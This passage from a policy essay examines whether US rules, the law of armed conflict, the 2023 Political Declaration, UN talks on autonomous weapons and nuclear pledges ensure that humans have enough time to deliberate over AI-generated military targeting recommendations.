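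Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in which an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks the software how to strike it. New intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already in the area, and the revised plan uses a bomb with a larger blast radius. The analyst, a commander and a military lawyer must quickly weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. People make every formal decision in this example, but the directive does not protect them from deciding too hastily.

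Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such tools. A named person would be accountable for each engagement, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The Pentagon would also have to keep logs and readable records of the model's reasoning, and have lawyers review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

Of these, the review requirement comes closest to protecting deliberation, but "carefully" is hard to enforce. An officer with a long queue could comply by clicking once at each stage. Logs may be more useful because they could settle disputes over review times, such as the one about Lavender. They also deserve more trust than a model's own account of its reasoning.

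CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system. That could bring Maven under the directive's testing and review requirements, though such a broad definition might also cover ordinary planning software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions. It points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. A commander could in principle lift those restrictions with an order, without changing the software.

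### New American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. At a congressional hearing on AI and targeting on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

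The memorandum covers decision-support software because it applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt. It requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. These requirements apply to the software, so a system could meet all of them even if its operator had five seconds per target. The memorandum also tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, examines the memorandum's consequences for governance, including that accountability rests with the military chain of command and not with outside regulators.

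The joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack, covers the captain's kind of software more directly. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new edition predicts a shift from systems where a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also predicts that AI will "increase the tempo of operations" and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems.

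The same doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and leaves commanders responsible for the timing of attacks, so they have the authority to slow down. But it doesn't set a pace that superiors must respect, so it gives little help to a commander under pressure to produce strikes. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but that doesn't establish how much time the human has to decide.

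The broadest but weakest of these rules is a 2021 Pentagon memo that sets out six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the 10 were tools for tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

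Ten projects are too few to represent the other 290, and some were at an early stage. Still, the staffing figures suggest a wider problem. The division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorized posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day".

Congress could turn some of this guidance into law. The defence act for fiscal 2026 already provides for a team that will write a standard way of assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. For 2027, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval did not make them law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House barely passed its version of the defence bill in July,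 while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the Iran war. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add AI safeguards to the bill.

The bill seems to have been unfinished in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon was then still planning to work with Congress on powers for its new Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September, complaining that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the defence committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense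 Readout* (2026). If Congress has not passed the bill by then, it lapses and the new committees would have to start again.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker used to plan it. Its main text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts versions of the duties below. Suppose a commander is considering a strike on the radar truck parked beside a warehouse.

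- **Verification:** the commander must do everything feasible to check that the truck is a military target.
- **Proportionality:** the commander must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** the commander must take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, such as choosing a smaller bomb or a different time, and must call off the strike if the truck turns out to be civilian.

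What the law requires depends on what is "feasible", which states generally take to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If the truck's radar is about to guide a missile, the commander can do little checking and may lawfully strike soon. If the truck will stay overnight, the commander can get another image and wait until the warehouse workers have gone home. In that case the law may require the commander to wait, although no American policy on AI does.

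The law is less clear when the attacker created the time pressure. A headquarters that demands a decision within 25 minutes just to raise its output can hardly claim that a second look was not practicable. But it might argue that a fast campaign stops the enemy from moving its radars, and the law does not specify how much weight that reason should have.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that software may inform legal judgements about an attack, but a person must decide whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. The law also calls for an assessment of information from all available sources, so relying only on one system's output is "unlikely to satisfy" it. The ICRC is most cautious about tools that recommend an action. In one of its examples, a system reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank, then advises striking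 it with long-range artillery. The 85% figure helps verify the target but doesn't measure the risk to civilians living nearby.

The committee acknowledges that faster and wider analysis could also help commanders meet their duties. It adds that time compression matters at the strategic level, where the response to a machine's analysis may avoid or escalate a conflict.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* is more permissive. It holds that the law places duties on people, not weapons, and that feasible precautions are a matter of reasonable care in the circumstances, including the time they would take and the risk to the mission. Military lawyers also cite the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet forces were pursuing him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged his decision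 by the situation as it honestly appeared to him. On this approach, no fixed amount of time would determine whether a decision was lawful.

That reply is a convincing argument against a universal minimum review time, but it doesn't excuse ignorance that a commander could easily have corrected. If a file in another database showed that a site had changed, as with the school in Minab, and staff had time to open the file, their honest belief in the old record is a weaker defence. The ICRC and the Pentagon's lawyers agree that people bear the responsibility, but they differ more over how much a person must check before accepting a machine's output.

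These rules also do not cover the main danger in the argument about decision compression, which is that an attack could widen a war. Proportionality considers only the harm to civilians from the attack itself. The captain in the strait is also not yet in an armed conflict, so the first legal test is self-defence, which requires an actual or imminent attack and a necessary response. A captain who had time to broadcast a warning would find it harder to show that firing was necessary, but here too the law does not specify how many minutes would be enough.

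### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. It covers military AI generally, including decision support. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It creates no legal duties and has no inspectors, which probably made it easier to join.

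The declaration is unusual in naming automation bias. States that endorse it should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand the systems' limits well enough to make sound judgements in context and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This provision fits the captain's situation better than anything in Directive 3000.09 because it concerns how a person treats advice.

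It also relies on training, which is one of the less certain remedies and can't help an officer who has 3.6 seconds per decision. A navy could comply by running the course without changing the screen or the deadline.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a result.

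The draft describes an autonomous weapon system roughly as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. Many states want to ban the systems that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban and has called such weapons "morally repugnant", according to NDTV.

The main military powers are less willing to accept new binding rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution on these weapons, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. The United States has also opposed a new treaty and preferred voluntary standards, partly on the ground that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. India considers a binding treaty premature. China has supported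 a ban but defines the banned weapons so narrowly that few systems would qualify.

Even if all of them agreed, a treaty with the draft's definition would not cover the captain's screen, because the captain decides whether to fire. Such a treaty might even encourage hasty approvals, since a military could stay outside the ban by having an officer confirm each target, whether or not that officer had time to think.

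### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had jointly said so. The statement is politically valuable, particularly because China had not joined the Political Declaration, but it is one sentence with no legal force and no way to verify compliance. Verification would require access to some of either country's most secret software.

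In an earlier and broader pledge, made in 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Under the Lima wording, software could interpret the radar and satellite data alone, so long as a president gave the order. The word "informing" in the 2022 pledge implies that people must also take part in judging the warning, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

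The February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration contained a similar commitment, which the final version dropped. American guidance from October 2024 barred using AI to remove people from the same critical actions, but it accompanied a Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 has rescinded along with its "associated guidance". NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether the prohibition survives there. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 still makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy covers how an order is carried out more clearly than how the president decides to give it.

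No nuclear-armed state openly argues that a machine should decide to launch. The harder disagreements are about binding limits and how much of the warning and planning AI may do. Under all of these pledges, a president with six minutes to think could still approve a launch based on a warning that software had assembled.
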